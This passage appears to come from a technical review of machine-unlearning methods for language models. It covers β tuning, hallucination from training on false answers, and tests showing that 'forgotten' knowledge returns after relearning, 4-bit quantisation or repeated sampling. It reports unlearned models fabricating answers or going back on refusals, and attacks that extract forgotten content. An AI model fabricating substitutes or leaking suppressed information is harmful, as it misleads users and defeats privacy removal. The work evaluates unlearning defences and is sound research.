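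Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, varied β and the learning rate together on MUSE's news articles with Llama-2-7B. They combined the NPO loss with an unusual way of adding the retain loss. In each step, they take the gradient of the retain loss and remove the part that lies along the forgetting gradient:

update direction = γ × g_f + g_r − [(g_f·g_r) ÷ (g_f·g_f)] × g_f,

where g_f and g_r are the gradients of the forgetting and retain losses and γ sets the strength of forgetting. The training step moves the parameters against this direction. What remains of the retain gradient is at right angles to g_f, so to a first approximation it neither helps nor hinders forgetting.

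With a large β, the model kept its knowledge of the retain set but failed to forget. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, no combination of settings made the model forget while keeping that knowledge. The best result came from a learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ with β = 0.05 and γ = 1. On MUSE's scale, knowledge of the forget set fell from 63.9 to 29.0, slightly below the retrained model's 33.1. Knowledge of the retain set fell from 55.2 to 46.7.

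For the other benchmarks, Reisizadeh and colleagues chose quite different values:

| Task | β | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| MUSE, Harry Potter books | 0.4 | 10⁻⁵ |
| MUSE, news articles | 0.05 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| WMDP, hazardous knowledge | 0.005 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The largest β is 80 times the smallest. The search covered 0.05 to 0.2 for TOFU and 0.001 to 0.01 for WMDP, so some of this spread reflects the choice of ranges. But there are also good reasons to expect that no single β will suit every task.

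### Answer length

NPO slows down sooner on long answers, because small drops in each token's probability can add up to a large log-ratio. At β = 0.1, NPO's weight halves when the original answer has lost 11 nats of log-probability. If each token starts with a probability of 0.99, the typical token in a ten-token answer has fallen to 0.33 by then, while in a 60-token answer it has fallen only to 0.82. NPO therefore slows down on the longer answer when the model can still reproduce most of it.

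The MUSE experiments of Reisizadeh and colleagues use passages of up to 2,048 tokens. Spread over a full passage, a drop of 11 nats in log-probability lowers the typical token's probability from 0.99 to about 0.985, a change too small to notice. In the simulation of Zhang and colleagues, the answer is a single label, which is forgotten once its log-probability falls by a few nats. This helps to explain why values between 1 and 10 worked there.

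Losses that average the log-probability over the tokens, such as SimNPO, need a much larger β to slow the updates by the same amount. A β value from one paper is therefore of little use in another unless both implementations treat length the same way.

In AltPO, the margin depends more on the words that differ than on the length of the answers, so a long pair that differs only in its last word may have a smaller margin than a short pair that differs from the start.

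### Learning rate and number of steps

In the simple model of training, β has no separate effect from the amount of training. Multiplying the earlier formula by 2β gives

β × margin + e^(β × margin) − 1 = 2β × D,

where D is the margin that training would reach without a brake. D is proportional to the learning rate and to the number of steps. If a developer halves β and doubles the number of steps, D doubles, β × D stays the same, and the final margin is twice as large at the same gradient weight.

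The formula also shows that β hardly matters in a short run. After five one-nat steps, the margin is 4.4 at β = 0.1 and 4.9 at β = 0.01. After 100 steps, the margins are 29 and 79, respectively. A sweep with a low learning rate could therefore make β seem unimportant, even though it could matter in a longer run with the same model.

Real training differs from this model because the AdamW optimiser divides each update by a running average of past gradient sizes. This cancels only part of the fall in the weights during training, because the average still includes the larger gradients from earlier steps. The falling weights therefore still slow training, but less than the formula suggests.

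### The balance with the retain loss

A retain loss can stop the margin from growing if its gradient opposes the gradient of the forget loss. When Reisizadeh and colleagues trained on the news articles with NPO and an ordinary retain loss, they found that the two gradients pointed in partly opposite directions for most of the run.

Suppose that the retain loss pushes a pair's margin back with a constant force, equal to a fraction r of the forgetting loss's force at full weight. The margin stops growing when the gradient weight has fallen to r, which happens at

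margin = ln(2/r − 1) ÷ β.

With r = 0.1 and β = 0.1, training settles at a margin of 29. Doubling the weight of the retain loss doubles r and lowers the margin to 22, while doubling β lowers it to 15, so β has more effect on how far forgetting goes. As β approaches 0, the margin at which training settles goes to infinity, and the retain loss can no longer stop the drift unless it is as strong as the forgetting loss at full weight.

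The real force isn't constant, but the calculation shows why a developer has to tune β and the retain-loss weight together. It also gives a reason to check whether a program's loss includes the factor 2/β. Without that factor, a sweep over β also changes the strength of the retain loss relative to forgetting, making it ten times as strong when β falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

How the two gradients are combined can affect forgetting and utility even when β stays the same. On TOFU's 10% task with Llama-3.2-1B, Reisizadeh and colleagues ran both ordinary NPO and their own method with a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. NPO reached a forget quality of 0.08 and a utility of 0.51. Their method reached 0.91 and 0.55, which are about 0.09 and 0.04 from the retrained model's scores. They tuned γ for their method but fixed NPO's retain-loss weight at 1, which may account for some of the difference.

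### A separate β for each pair

A single β weights all pairs by the same rule, even when one original answer starts 40 nats ahead of its perturbed version and another only 5, as in the section on the reference model. At β = 0.1, both pairs lose half their weight at a margin of 11. At that point, the first original answer is still 29 nats ahead and the second is 6 behind.

A developer could correct this by setting

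β for a pair = ln 3 ÷ the original answer's starting lead.

Each pair would then lose half its weight by the time its two answers become equally probable. The first pair would get a β of 0.027 and the second 0.22. The calculation needs only the reference log-probabilities, which the program has already stored.

ε-DPO, a method from 2025 for ordinary preference training, also gives each pair its own β, but adjusts it during training. It estimates how a slightly higher or lower β would change the model's preference between the two answers, and moves that pair's β accordingly.

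Equal probability is only a rough target for forgetting, because a retrained model would still favour the true answer to some questions. A β chosen to reach equal probability would push the answer pairs for those questions too far.

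## What harm does training on false answers do?

AltPO teaches a model to prefer false statements. The people in TOFU are fictional, so the false answers mislead nobody. When the person is real, the model learns to make false claims about them, and it may also start making things up about other subjects.

### Made-up biographies of famous people

The first signs of such a spread came from the benchmark in *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which targets 200 famous people chosen by their Wikipedia page views. Developers get each person's name and the original model, but no forget set or retain set. Jin and colleagues reason that supplying the sensitive text again could leak it, and that it is practically impossible to trace every document that taught a model about a celebrity. The benchmark contains 13,131 questions about the targets, over half of them worded to trick the model into revealing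 what it should have forgotten, and 11,379 about neighbouring facts. For example, a model that has forgotten Stephen King shouldn't be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

In the DPO baseline, the model writes both answers in each pair. The rejected answer is a short biography of the person. For the preferred answer, a prompt tells the model that it doesn't know the person and asks it to make up a biography. Training includes no retain loss.

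The table gives averages for Llama-3-8B over 100 people, each of whom the model was trained to forget separately. The first two columns measure overlap with the correct answers. TriviaQA is a general-knowledge quiz. "Full" training changes all the weights, while LoRA trains only a small set of added ones.

| Method | Forget questions | Neighbouring facts | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 79.6 | 90.7 | 53.5 |
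| Gradient ascent (full) | 41.9 | 79.0 | 52.5 |
| NPO (full) | 26.2 | 72.6 | 41.2 |
| DPO (full) | 41.9 | 55.2 | 25.8 |
| DPO (LoRA) | 69.5 | 85.6 | 55.5 |

With full training, gradient ascent and DPO made the model forget exactly the same amount, but DPO erased three times as much neighbouring knowledge. DPO also halved the TriviaQA score, while gradient ascent lowered it by one point. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to DPO's objective, which rewards the model for fabricating. With LoRA, DPO did not lower the TriviaQA score, but it also made the model forget little. On Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, full DPO training cut neighbouring knowledge from 58.3 to 40.1. The TriviaQA score stayed at 15.1, which was already so low that it had little room to fall.

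The printed examples include a DPO model that gave Warren Buffett's birth year as 1920 instead of 1930 and another that credited "You Oughta Know" to "Alanis Nashe". But NPO models, which never trained on a false answer, also produced false statements, including one that Taylor Lautner, not Taylor Swift, had gone to school in Wyomissing. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) describes this as a general dilemma: aggressive unlearning harms utility, while cautious unlearning leaves a fluent model that replaces the missing information with new fabrications.

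### Retain cost and hallucination cost

*On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, by Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), examines the problem with RWKU+, which adds new measures to RWKU. Two of them are ratios:

retain cost = accuracy lost on the retain set ÷ accuracy lost on the forget set,

hallucination cost = fall in the non-hallucination rate ÷ accuracy lost on the forget set.

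The retain set here is RWKU's questions about neighbouring facts. NPO, for example, reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 0.921 to 0.731 on the retain set and from 0.923 to 0.351 on the forget set. Its retain cost is the first drop divided by the second, 0.19 ÷ 0.57 = 0.33. The non-hallucination rate comes from HaluEval, a large collection of user questions and chatbot answers in which people have marked the hallucinations.

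| Model | Method | Forget set | Retain set | Retain cost | Non-hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Before unlearning | 0.923 | 0.921 | – | 0.708 |
| | Gradient ascent | 0.468 | 0.793 | 0.28 | 0.657 |
| | NPO | 0.351 | 0.731 | 0.33 | 0.662 |
| | Refusals, plain training | 0.517 | 0.741 | 0.44 | 0.851 |
| | DPO with refusals | 0.452 | 0.689 | 0.54 | 0.918 |
| | AltPO | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.61 | 0.454 |
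| | DPO with false passages | 0.368 | 0.410 | 0.92 | 0.449 |
| | False passages, plain training | 0.624 | 0.532 | 1.30 | 0.382 |
| Mistral-7B | Before unlearning | 0.799 | 0.825 | – | 0.819 |
| | Gradient ascent | 0.263 | 0.584 | 0.45 | 0.772 |
| | NPO | 0.454 | 0.650 | 0.51 | 0.795 |
| | Refusals, plain training | 0.298 | 0.574 | 0.50 | 0.764 |
| | DPO with refusals | 0.556 | 0.684 | 0.58 | 0.715 |
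| | AltPO | 0.281 | 0.455 | 0.71 | 0.566 |
| | DPO with false passages | 0.300 | 0.371 | 0.91 | 0.335 |
| | False passages, plain training | 0.651 | 0.590 | 1.60 | 0.706 |

(The published retain cost of 0.54 for DPO with refusals on Llama doesn't match the accuracies beside it, which give 0.49.)

The three methods that train on false statements have the highest retain costs on both models. AltPO has the lowest retain cost of the three, but on Llama it is still nearly twice NPO's. AltPO's hallucination cost is 0.40 on Llama and 0.49 on Mistral, compared with 0.08 and 0.07 for NPO.

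Refusal training appears to make Llama more truthful, raising its non-hallucination rate from 0.708 to as much as 0.918, but Mistral shows no such improvement. Ye and colleagues suspect that the refusal-trained Llama models refuse too often and that the scoring happens to favour refusals. The gap between refusals and false answers on Llama is therefore partly an artefact.

### Lost knowledge or a habit of inventing?

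Ye and colleagues call the second kind of damage hallucination spillover. They define it as a higher probability of wrong answers on unrelated subjects, caused by training on the forget set. They want to distinguish a model that has acquired a bias towards making things up from one that has only lost knowledge. Their definition can't do this, because a model that has only lost knowledge will also give more wrong answers.

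Three of the Mistral models can be compared more fairly because they lost about the same amount of retain-set knowledge. Plain training on false passages left retain accuracy at 0.590 and the non-hallucination rate at 0.706, compared with 0.584 and 0.772 for gradient ascent and 0.574 and 0.764 for plain refusal training. Training on false passages therefore lowered the non-hallucination rate by about 0.06 more than the other two methods did, and a learnt habit of fabrication may explain the difference. AltPO lowered the rate on the same model by much more, 0.25 in total, but it also lost more knowledge than these three models. No method without false answers lost as much, so it is unknown how much of AltPO's fall comes from lost knowledge and how much from learnt fabrication.

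Standard tests can also miss damage from methods that use no false answers. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) generated questions designed to find harmless knowledge that unlearning had destroyed. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 98.7% of these questions, even though its scores on standard benchmarks had not fallen severely.

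### False answers that contradict one another

Ye and colleagues attribute the heavy damage to knowledge the model should keep to knowledge conflict. If a model writes each false passage independently, one may place Stephen King's birth in Beijing and another in Tokyo. Less obvious conflicts arise when separate changes to facts about a father and a grandfather produce an impossible family.

They looked for the effect by comparing the gradients from pairs of training passages. The cosine similarity of two gradients is positive if a step that helps the model learn one passage also helps it learn the other, and negative if it hinders it. Fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages about a person had negative similarity, compared with nearly half of pairs of false passages written without any constraint. Earlier work on other tasks has linked such conflicts between gradients to unstable training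 and large, destructive changes to the weights.

Their remedy is a conflict-free pipeline with three stages:

1. Extract the person's attributes, such as birth date, birthplace, education and family, from a biography.
2. Have a language model replace them with false values that are consistent with one another. A birthplace of Beijing, for instance, requires China as the country.
3. Generate 500 passages from this false profile, check each one by pattern matching, and regenerate any that depart from it.

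The mean similarity rose to 0.694, and almost no pair had a negative similarity. The new passages are therefore even more similar by this measure than true ones, perhaps partly because all 500 repeat a single short profile.

Ye and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B on mixtures of consistent and unconstrained passages. The last column shows the drop in retain-set accuracy that these scores imply if the model started from the accuracies in the previous table.

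| Share of consistent passages | Forget set | Retain set | TriviaQA | Implied retain cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.475 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.479 | 0.562 | 0.484 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.502 | 0.577 | 0.476 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.482 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.478 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.376 | 0.566 | 0.441 | 0.65 |

They conclude that even a small share of contradictory passages spoils unlearning, because forgetting improved only when none remained. The retain scores support that conclusion less. Making every passage consistent helped the model forget more but preserve no more knowledge, and its TriviaQA score fell slightly. The best retain score came from the mixture with 10% unconstrained passages. All the runs used the same random seed, so the sudden jump in forgetting between 90% and 100% constrained passages may not be reliable.

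Even without contradictions, the implied retain cost of 0.65 is about twice that of NPO. Training settings seem to matter at least as much as consistency, since the 0% row and the "false passages, plain training" row in the previous table use the same kind of training but have retain costs of 0.80 and 1.30. The mixtures were not run on HaluEval, and their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, stayed between 0.50 and 0.51, so there is no evidence that consistency reduces hallucination.

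### How much of this applies to AltPO?

The experiments on conflict used ordinary next-token training on false passages, without a rejected answer. In AltPO, every pair for the same question also pushes down the same original answer, which gives the pairs something in common. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of two perturbed answers, and g₋ the gradient for the original answer. When the gradient weights are equal, the agreement between the two pairs depends on

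(g₁ − g₋)·(g₂ − g₋) = g₁·g₂ − g₁·g₋ − g₂·g₋ + g₋·g₋.

The last term is always positive. Suppose that all three gradients have length 1, that the gradients of the two perturbed answers have a cosine similarity of −0.2, and that neither overlaps with the original answer's gradient, g₋. The gradients of the two pairs then have a similarity of +0.4. If g₋ has a length of only 0.2, as it might at the start of training when the model knows the original answer very well, the similarity is −0.15. A rejected answer therefore reduces the conflict, but mostly later in training.

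Retain cost also compares methods that have forgotten different amounts, which assumes that damage grows in proportion to forgetting. The results of Jin and colleagues suggest that it may not. By the same formula, their DPO baseline has a retain cost of 0.50 with LoRA, where it forgets little, and 0.94 with full training. Comparing methods at similar levels of forgetting avoids this problem, and training on false answers still does more damage in these experiments. On Mistral, AltPO left forget-set accuracy at 0.281 and retain accuracy at 0.455, while gradient ascent left them at 0.263 and 0.584. On Llama, DPO with false passages forgot about as much as NPO but kept far less (0.410 against 0.731).

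It is less certain whether Ye and colleagues tested AltPO as Mekala and colleagues designed it. The original method includes a retain loss, and Qin and colleagues also used one when they ran AltPO. Ye and colleagues built on the RWKU code, which comes from a benchmark without a retain set. They mention the alternative answers when describing AltPO but no retain loss, so they probably left it out. The comparison with NPO would still be fair if neither method had one, but it would show only what false answers do to a model trained without a retain loss.

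### Why did contradictory answers help on TOFU?

Mekala and colleagues got better forget quality on TOFU with five different perturbed answers than with one. Those answers contradict one another, as the unconstrained passages do. For example, Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a florist in one answer and a dentist in another. The researchers had different goals for the model, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

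Mekala and colleagues wanted the model to be unsure. Suppose training presents five different jobs equally often after "working as a". Next-token loss is lowest when the model gives each job a probability of 0.2. At that point the five gradients with respect to the raw scores sum to zero, but any two of them have a cosine similarity of −0.25. A model that has learnt exactly the intended spread of guesses will therefore still show conflicting gradients.

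Ye and colleagues measured whether the model gives the correct answer. Spreading probability over several false answers can leave the correct one most likely if training doesn't also lower its probability. For example, if the true birthplace keeps a probability of 0.25 and five false ones have 0.15 each, the true one is still the most likely answer. If a single false birthplace had the full 0.75, the model would be more likely to give that instead. This could explain why consistent passages improved forgetting in plain training, although this explanation would predict a gradual improvement instead of the jump at 100%. AltPO directly lowers the probability of the original answer, so it depends less on having a single likely false answer.

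Consistency has a drawback too, because 500 passages with the same false birthplace may teach a model to state it with great confidence.

The benchmarks also differ in when the model learned the facts. It learned TOFU's during fine-tuning and RWKU's during its original training. *The Dual Nature of Unlearning* compares the two situations using 28,600 facts from Wikidata. Fine-tuning a model on the forget data before unlearning made forgetting smoother and retention 10% to 50% higher. AltPO's good results on TOFU may therefore be partly due to an easier task. Neither group has run AltPO on RWKU with and without a retain loss, and with consistent and contradictory answers, which would separate these explanations.

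### Containing the damage

Mekala and colleagues respond to the RWKU results by arguing that ordinary training on retain data keeps invented answers from spreading beyond the forget set. Their TOFU results fit this, since AltPO preserved the model's utility, but the utility score doesn't measure hallucination as HaluEval does. RWKU's designers withheld retain data because a developer can use only a small sample of everything a model knows, and a poorly chosen sample may protect the wrong knowledge.

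The low-confidence filter that Mekala and colleagues suggest could remove false answers about the forgotten person, but they didn't test it. It would have to remove invented answers but keep true ones that the model is unsure about.

A developer can also add refusal training after unlearning. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this on hazardous biology questions, using RMU rather than AltPO. RMU scrambles a model's internal representations of the forget set. After RMU alone, the model refused only 1.4% of the questions. Two passes of training on "I don't know" answers raised this to 63%, but the model refused both the original question and a follow-up in only 26% of cases.

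Their own method, ReVa, trains the model's internal activations on forget-set text to resemble its activations when it refuses a question. The refusal rate was then 61% at first and 45% after the follow-up. When they applied ReVa to a model unlearned with BLUR, the method of Reisizadeh and colleagues, the rates were 64% and 63%. Training a model to refuse after unlearning can therefore work, but a model that says "I don't know" once may still answer when asked again.

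### Should an unlearned model guess or refuse?

Guessing is defensible if the retrained model is the standard, since that model would often guess too. *CiPO* favours guessing, partly because refusals can reveal what a developer removed and can spread to harmless questions.

Gu and colleagues reject that standard. They think an honest model should admit that it no longer knows something and keep to that answer when asked again. They count invented substitutes as dishonest because, for the user, "fabricated substitutes are more misleading than explicit uncertainty". In one of their examples, a model that had undergone unlearning with RMU made up a description of Vioxx, a painkiller that left the market because of severe cardiovascular risks. Someone who relied on such an answer could come to harm, even if a retrained model would have made the same mistake.

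The objection is even stronger when the false answer is about a real person. A reader who is told that Warren Buffett was born in 1920 cannot tell that the date came from an attempt to protect somebody's privacy. Gu and colleagues, like Mekala and colleagues, discuss the harm to the reader. The person described may also object, because they asked for information to be removed and it was replaced with false information.

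Refusals need not spread as far as *CiPO* warns. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trained a model to answer questions from the forget set with "No idea", then asked it 400 questions on neighbouring subjects, each in ten wordings. The model refused in 3.4% of its answers, ranging from 0.5% for questions on space missions to 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars.

A model can also avoid both options by answering more generally. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on RWKU to give useful answers about the wider topic without revealing anything specific to the person. They used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their relative scores. For one version, another language model gave high scores to broad, helpful answers that didn't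 reveal such details.

That version, with 7 billion parameters, gave helpful information on the wider topic in 98% of its answers and leaked in 2% (medians over ten people). It learnt to answer this way only after ordinary training on examples of such answers. The judge also marked 78% of the answers as refusing or avoiding the question. An answer can have more than one label, so many evidently avoided the question while still giving useful information.

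Balbastre and colleagues also trained some versions to refuse and others to avoid refusing. Overlap with the correct answers on RWKU's forget questions fell in all of them. At 3 billion parameters, it fell by 0.26 for the version trained to refuse and by 0.22 for one trained not to. Readers therefore can't tell from a low RWKU forget score whether a model refuses, makes something up or talks about the wider topic.

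## Is the knowledge gone, or only less likely to be said?

A low forget score also doesn't show whether the model still holds the fact. The AltPO loss falls whenever the perturbed answer becomes more likely relative to the original, and no term in the loss measures what the model stores internally.

Training can make an answer unlikely with only a small change to the model. Suppose a model gives "civil" a probability of 0.99 and "florist" 0.01 after "her father working as a". Swapping the two probabilities takes a shift of 9.2 in the difference between their raw scores. Training could produce that shift in the last layer, where the model turns its internal state into raw scores, and leave the layers that recall the father's job almost unchanged. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that, in unlearning generally, small weight changes near the output can make accuracy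 collapse while the deeper representations stay intact, and that further training can reverse those changes just as easily.

The loss doesn't guarantee that the knowledge stays in the model, since its gradient reaches every layer. Experiments are needed to tell whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed. They need a model retrained without the facts as a control, because that model would also learn the facts if trained on them. If the unlearned model relearns a fact faster than the control does, or recovers it without seeing it again, unlearning has probably only suppressed the fact.

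### Brief retraining

Fan and colleagues tested NPO and their own SimNPO, which has no reference model, on TOFU's 5% task. After unlearning, they trained each model for three passes on 40 of the 200 forget questions, either chosen at random (in five separate draws) or chosen for having the shortest answers. Forget quality fell during this training, more slowly for SimNPO than for NPO. NPO did worse when retrained on the short answers than on the random ones, which fits the claim that it forgets short answers less thoroughly. But a model that had never seen the facts would also learn something from those 40 questions, so the fall doesn't by itself prove that the facts were still in the model after NPO or SimNPO.

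Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test of this for AltPO. They sent a model a stream of requests to remove scientific abstracts and computer code, then briefly fine-tuned it again. In their main experiments, they did this with the whole forget set. The table compares AltPO with NPO without a retain loss. Yi-6B, the model they used for this task, started with an accuracy of 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

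| Learning rate | Stage | AltPO, forget set | AltPO, retain set | NPO, forget set | NPO, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Unlearned | 41.7 | 56.2 | 78.3 | 64.1 |
| | Relearned | 77.6 | 63.5 | 81.2 | 65.5 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Unlearned | 19.8 | 43.1 | 51.0 | 52.3 |
| | Relearned | 75.9 | 62.1 | 82.7 | 65.5 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Unlearned | 4.8 | 11.6 | 37.8 | 37.9 |
| | Relearned | 52.4 | 58.7 | 57.0 | 45.6 |

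At the two lower learning rates, relearning reversed almost all of AltPO's forgetting. At the highest rate, forget-set accuracy stayed 26.5 points below its starting value after relearning, but unlearning had also reduced retain-set accuracy to 11.6%. Relearning repaired most of the retain-set damage, so the final AltPO model had lost far more on the forget set than on the retain set, whereas NPO had lost about 20 points on both. This is modest evidence that AltPO's lasting effects are better targeted than NPO's, but producing them involved a collapse in the model's performance that no developer would want.

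These results lack a control because Xu and colleagues give no scores for a retrained model. Training on the whole forget set also teaches its contents afresh. At the two lower learning rates, the relearned NPO models scored higher on the forget set than the original model had, which is a sign that this happened. It is also unusual to apply AltPO to abstracts and code.

Another experiment varied the amount and kind of text used for relearning, but only after unlearning by gradient ascent, which had reduced forget-set accuracy to zero. The amounts in the table are relative to the size of the forget set, and the other columns show forget-set accuracy after relearning.

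| Amount of text | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

Training on unrelated text brought accuracy back to 65.7%, though that text can't have retaught the forgotten material. Some of that accuracy must come from ordinary language ability, since a model that can write again will predict many of the words in an abstract it has never seen. Comparison with a model retrained without the forgotten material would show how much of the 65.7% is memory.

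Xu and colleagues also measured how far the average activation in each layer had moved along the two main directions in which the original model's activations vary. For AltPO, the mean distance on forget-set text was 2.3 at the lowest learning rate and 31.8 at the highest. After relearning, these distances fell to 0.6 and 14.9. Across their experiments, a large distance after unlearning predicted poor recovery, so a developer could use it as a warning sign without running the relearning test.

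They looked for a method that permanently removes the forget set and leaves everything else intact, and found one candidate. It uses gradient ascent and a retain loss, and updates only the most influential weights. Relearning raised forget-set accuracy from 37.8% to only 46.9%, and retain-set accuracy ended at 58.3%. However, the relearning text came from the retain set and was half the size of the removal request. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set itself was enough to restore performance, so they call the result only "seemingly" irreversible.

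### Rounding the weights

Developers often compress a model before releasing it by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantisation. The usual rule is

rounded weight = Δ × round(weight ÷ Δ),

Δ = largest weight in the block ÷ (2^(bits − 1) − 1).

With 4 bits and a largest weight of 0.70, the rounding step Δ is 0.10. If unlearning has moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, both values round to 0.30 and the change disappears. Rounding can therefore undo unlearning without further training or exposure to the forgotten text.

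Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* that, on MUSE's news articles, unlearned models kept an average of about 13% of the original model's knowledge at full precision and about 54% after 4-bit rounding. The table shows their results for NPO with a retain loss, next to the retrained model's scores from Fan and colleagues.

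| Model | Word-for-word recall | Knowledge of forget set | Knowledge of retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, full precision | 0.3 | 46.1 | 38.6 |
| NPO, 4 bits | 33.2 | 51.4 | 48.2 |
| NPO with their remedy, 4 bits | 21.8 | 34.3 | 37.2 |
| Retrained, full precision | 20.8 | 33.3 | 53.8 |

At full precision, the NPO model could reproduce almost none of the articles. Rounding raised recall well above the retrained model's level. Knowledge of the retain set also partly recovered, so rounding seems to have moved the model part of the way back to its state before unlearning.

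They explain this by the forgetting loss, which rises steeply around the unlearned weights, so a small change to the weights in any direction undoes the forgetting. Their remedy simulates rounding of the most sensitive weights during training and updates only the layers that matter most for forgetting. It brought both forget-set scores close to the retrained model's, but the model lost more retain-set knowledge.

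The results in this table don't carry over directly to AltPO. Its good utility scores on TOFU suggest that it changes the weights only a little, and rounding can erase small changes. Even if AltPO passed the rounding test, the knowledge could still be there. After 100 rounds of gradient ascent, the model that Xu and colleagues tested still had 0% forget-set accuracy when rounded to 4 bits, but relearning raised it to 78.2%.

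### Asking repeatedly and in other words

Most evaluations generate one answer per question by taking the most probable token at every step, as Mekala and colleagues did for AltPO. Chatbots usually sample their answers instead, so a user who asks again may get a different reply. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) shows that testing only the answer built from the most probable tokens can make unlearning look successful when it is not, and proposes evaluating the whole distribution of answers.

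*Leak@k* (2025) objects that their method averages leakage over the samples, when what matters to a persistent user is whether any of them leaks. If each answer reveals the fact with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(at least one leak in k answers) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each answer independently has a 2% chance of leaking the information, the chance of at least one leak in 50 answers is 64%. *Leak@k* also gives an example in which sampling one unlikely token makes the rest of the leak more likely. Once the model has sampled the first sensitive token, "1", it assigns much higher probability to the sensitive tokens that follow.

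In the earlier example of a refusal-trained model, the first token of the original answer had a probability of 0.01 and the next eleven had 0.99 each, so the model would produce the whole answer in about 0.9% of samples. The chance of seeing it at least once in 100 samples is 59%.

AltPO lowers the probability of the whole original answer more evenly than that. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the original answers had an average per-token probability of 0.09 after AltPO, slightly below the retrained model's 0.12. At 0.09 per token, a twelve-token answer would practically never appear word for word. A leak would more probably be a rewording, which this measure doesn't detect. The number of leaks also needs to be compared with a retrained model's, because that model will sometimes guess a writer's genre correctly if asked 50 times.

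Rewording the question is a test that takes less work. Dorna and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Stickland in which simple paraphrases raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold. Forget quality on TOFU does little to reveal this problem, because it rewords the answer but keeps the question as it was in training. Like rounding, though, paraphrasing can miss knowledge that relearning brings back. When Xu and colleagues paraphrased the questions for their gradient-ascent model, its accuracy was 0.03%. With worked examples from the forget set in the prompt, it was 0.01%.

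Refusals carry a separate risk. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* that models trained to forget with NPO, refusal-based DPO or a related method can reveal what their developers wanted them to forget.

### A competition entry that barely forgot

SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, included an unlearning task in 2025. Teams received a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that had memorised invented stories, invented biographies with personal details, and real documents from its training data. They had to make the model forget some of each.

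Sabzevari, Molazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *NLPART at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, entered two versions of DPO. The first closely resembles AltPO because it used substitute answers from another model. That model, Phi-4, wrote several candidates for each question, and the team kept the one that shared the fewest words with the original answer. The second version used variants of "I do not know" as the substitutes. For the retain set, both versions reversed the roles and made the correct answer the preferred one. Training ran for three passes with β = 0.5, within a limit of one hour on a single graphics processor.

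| Preferred answer | Forgetting and retention | Resistance to membership inference | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Phi-4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.495 | 0.165 |
| "I do not know" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.423 | 0.141 |

The first column is a harmonic mean of twelve scores, so a single zero makes it zero. The second column is less ambiguous. It is 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|, where AUC measures how well an attack tells forget-set texts from texts the model never saw. A score of 0 means the attack separated them perfectly. The team concluded that the model still remembered much of what it should have forgotten. Next-token training on the same substitutes failed just as badly.

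The MMLU score suggests that training changed the Phi-4 version very little. The organisers required an accuracy of at least 0.371, or 75% of the original model's, so the original model scored about 0.495, the same as this version. The value of β may be part of the reason. At β = 0.5, a pair loses half its initial weight in training once the substitute's probability relative to the original answer's has risen ninefold, which is a tiny shift when the original answer starts out billions of times more probable. The team didn't try other values, and the short training time may have mattered too.

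The entry still came 11th out of 26. The final score is the average of the three columns, so a model that had forgotten nothing could rank respectably by keeping its general knowledge.

### Which measures can be trusted?

Other benchmarks have weaknesses of this kind. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, uses attacks on particular methods to illustrate how features that many benchmarks share can make progress look greater than it is. It doesn't single out any benchmark as bad, and acknowledges that a comprehensive one would be extremely hard to build.

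*Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how individual measures fail. If the reference answer is "The author of the Harry Potter series is J.K. Rowling", the correct reply "J.K. Rowling is their author" shares less wording with it than the wrong reply "The author of the Harry Potter series is Jhon". A measure based on shared wording would therefore rate the correct reply as showing more forgetting. Multiple-choice tests can also mislead, because a model can often work out the right option without remembering it.

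They also found that forget quality is unstable. They took models retrained without the forget set, which score a perfect 1 by definition, and made them forget other data. The score on the original forget set fell to 0.46 for Llama-2-7B and 0.37 for Phi-1.5.

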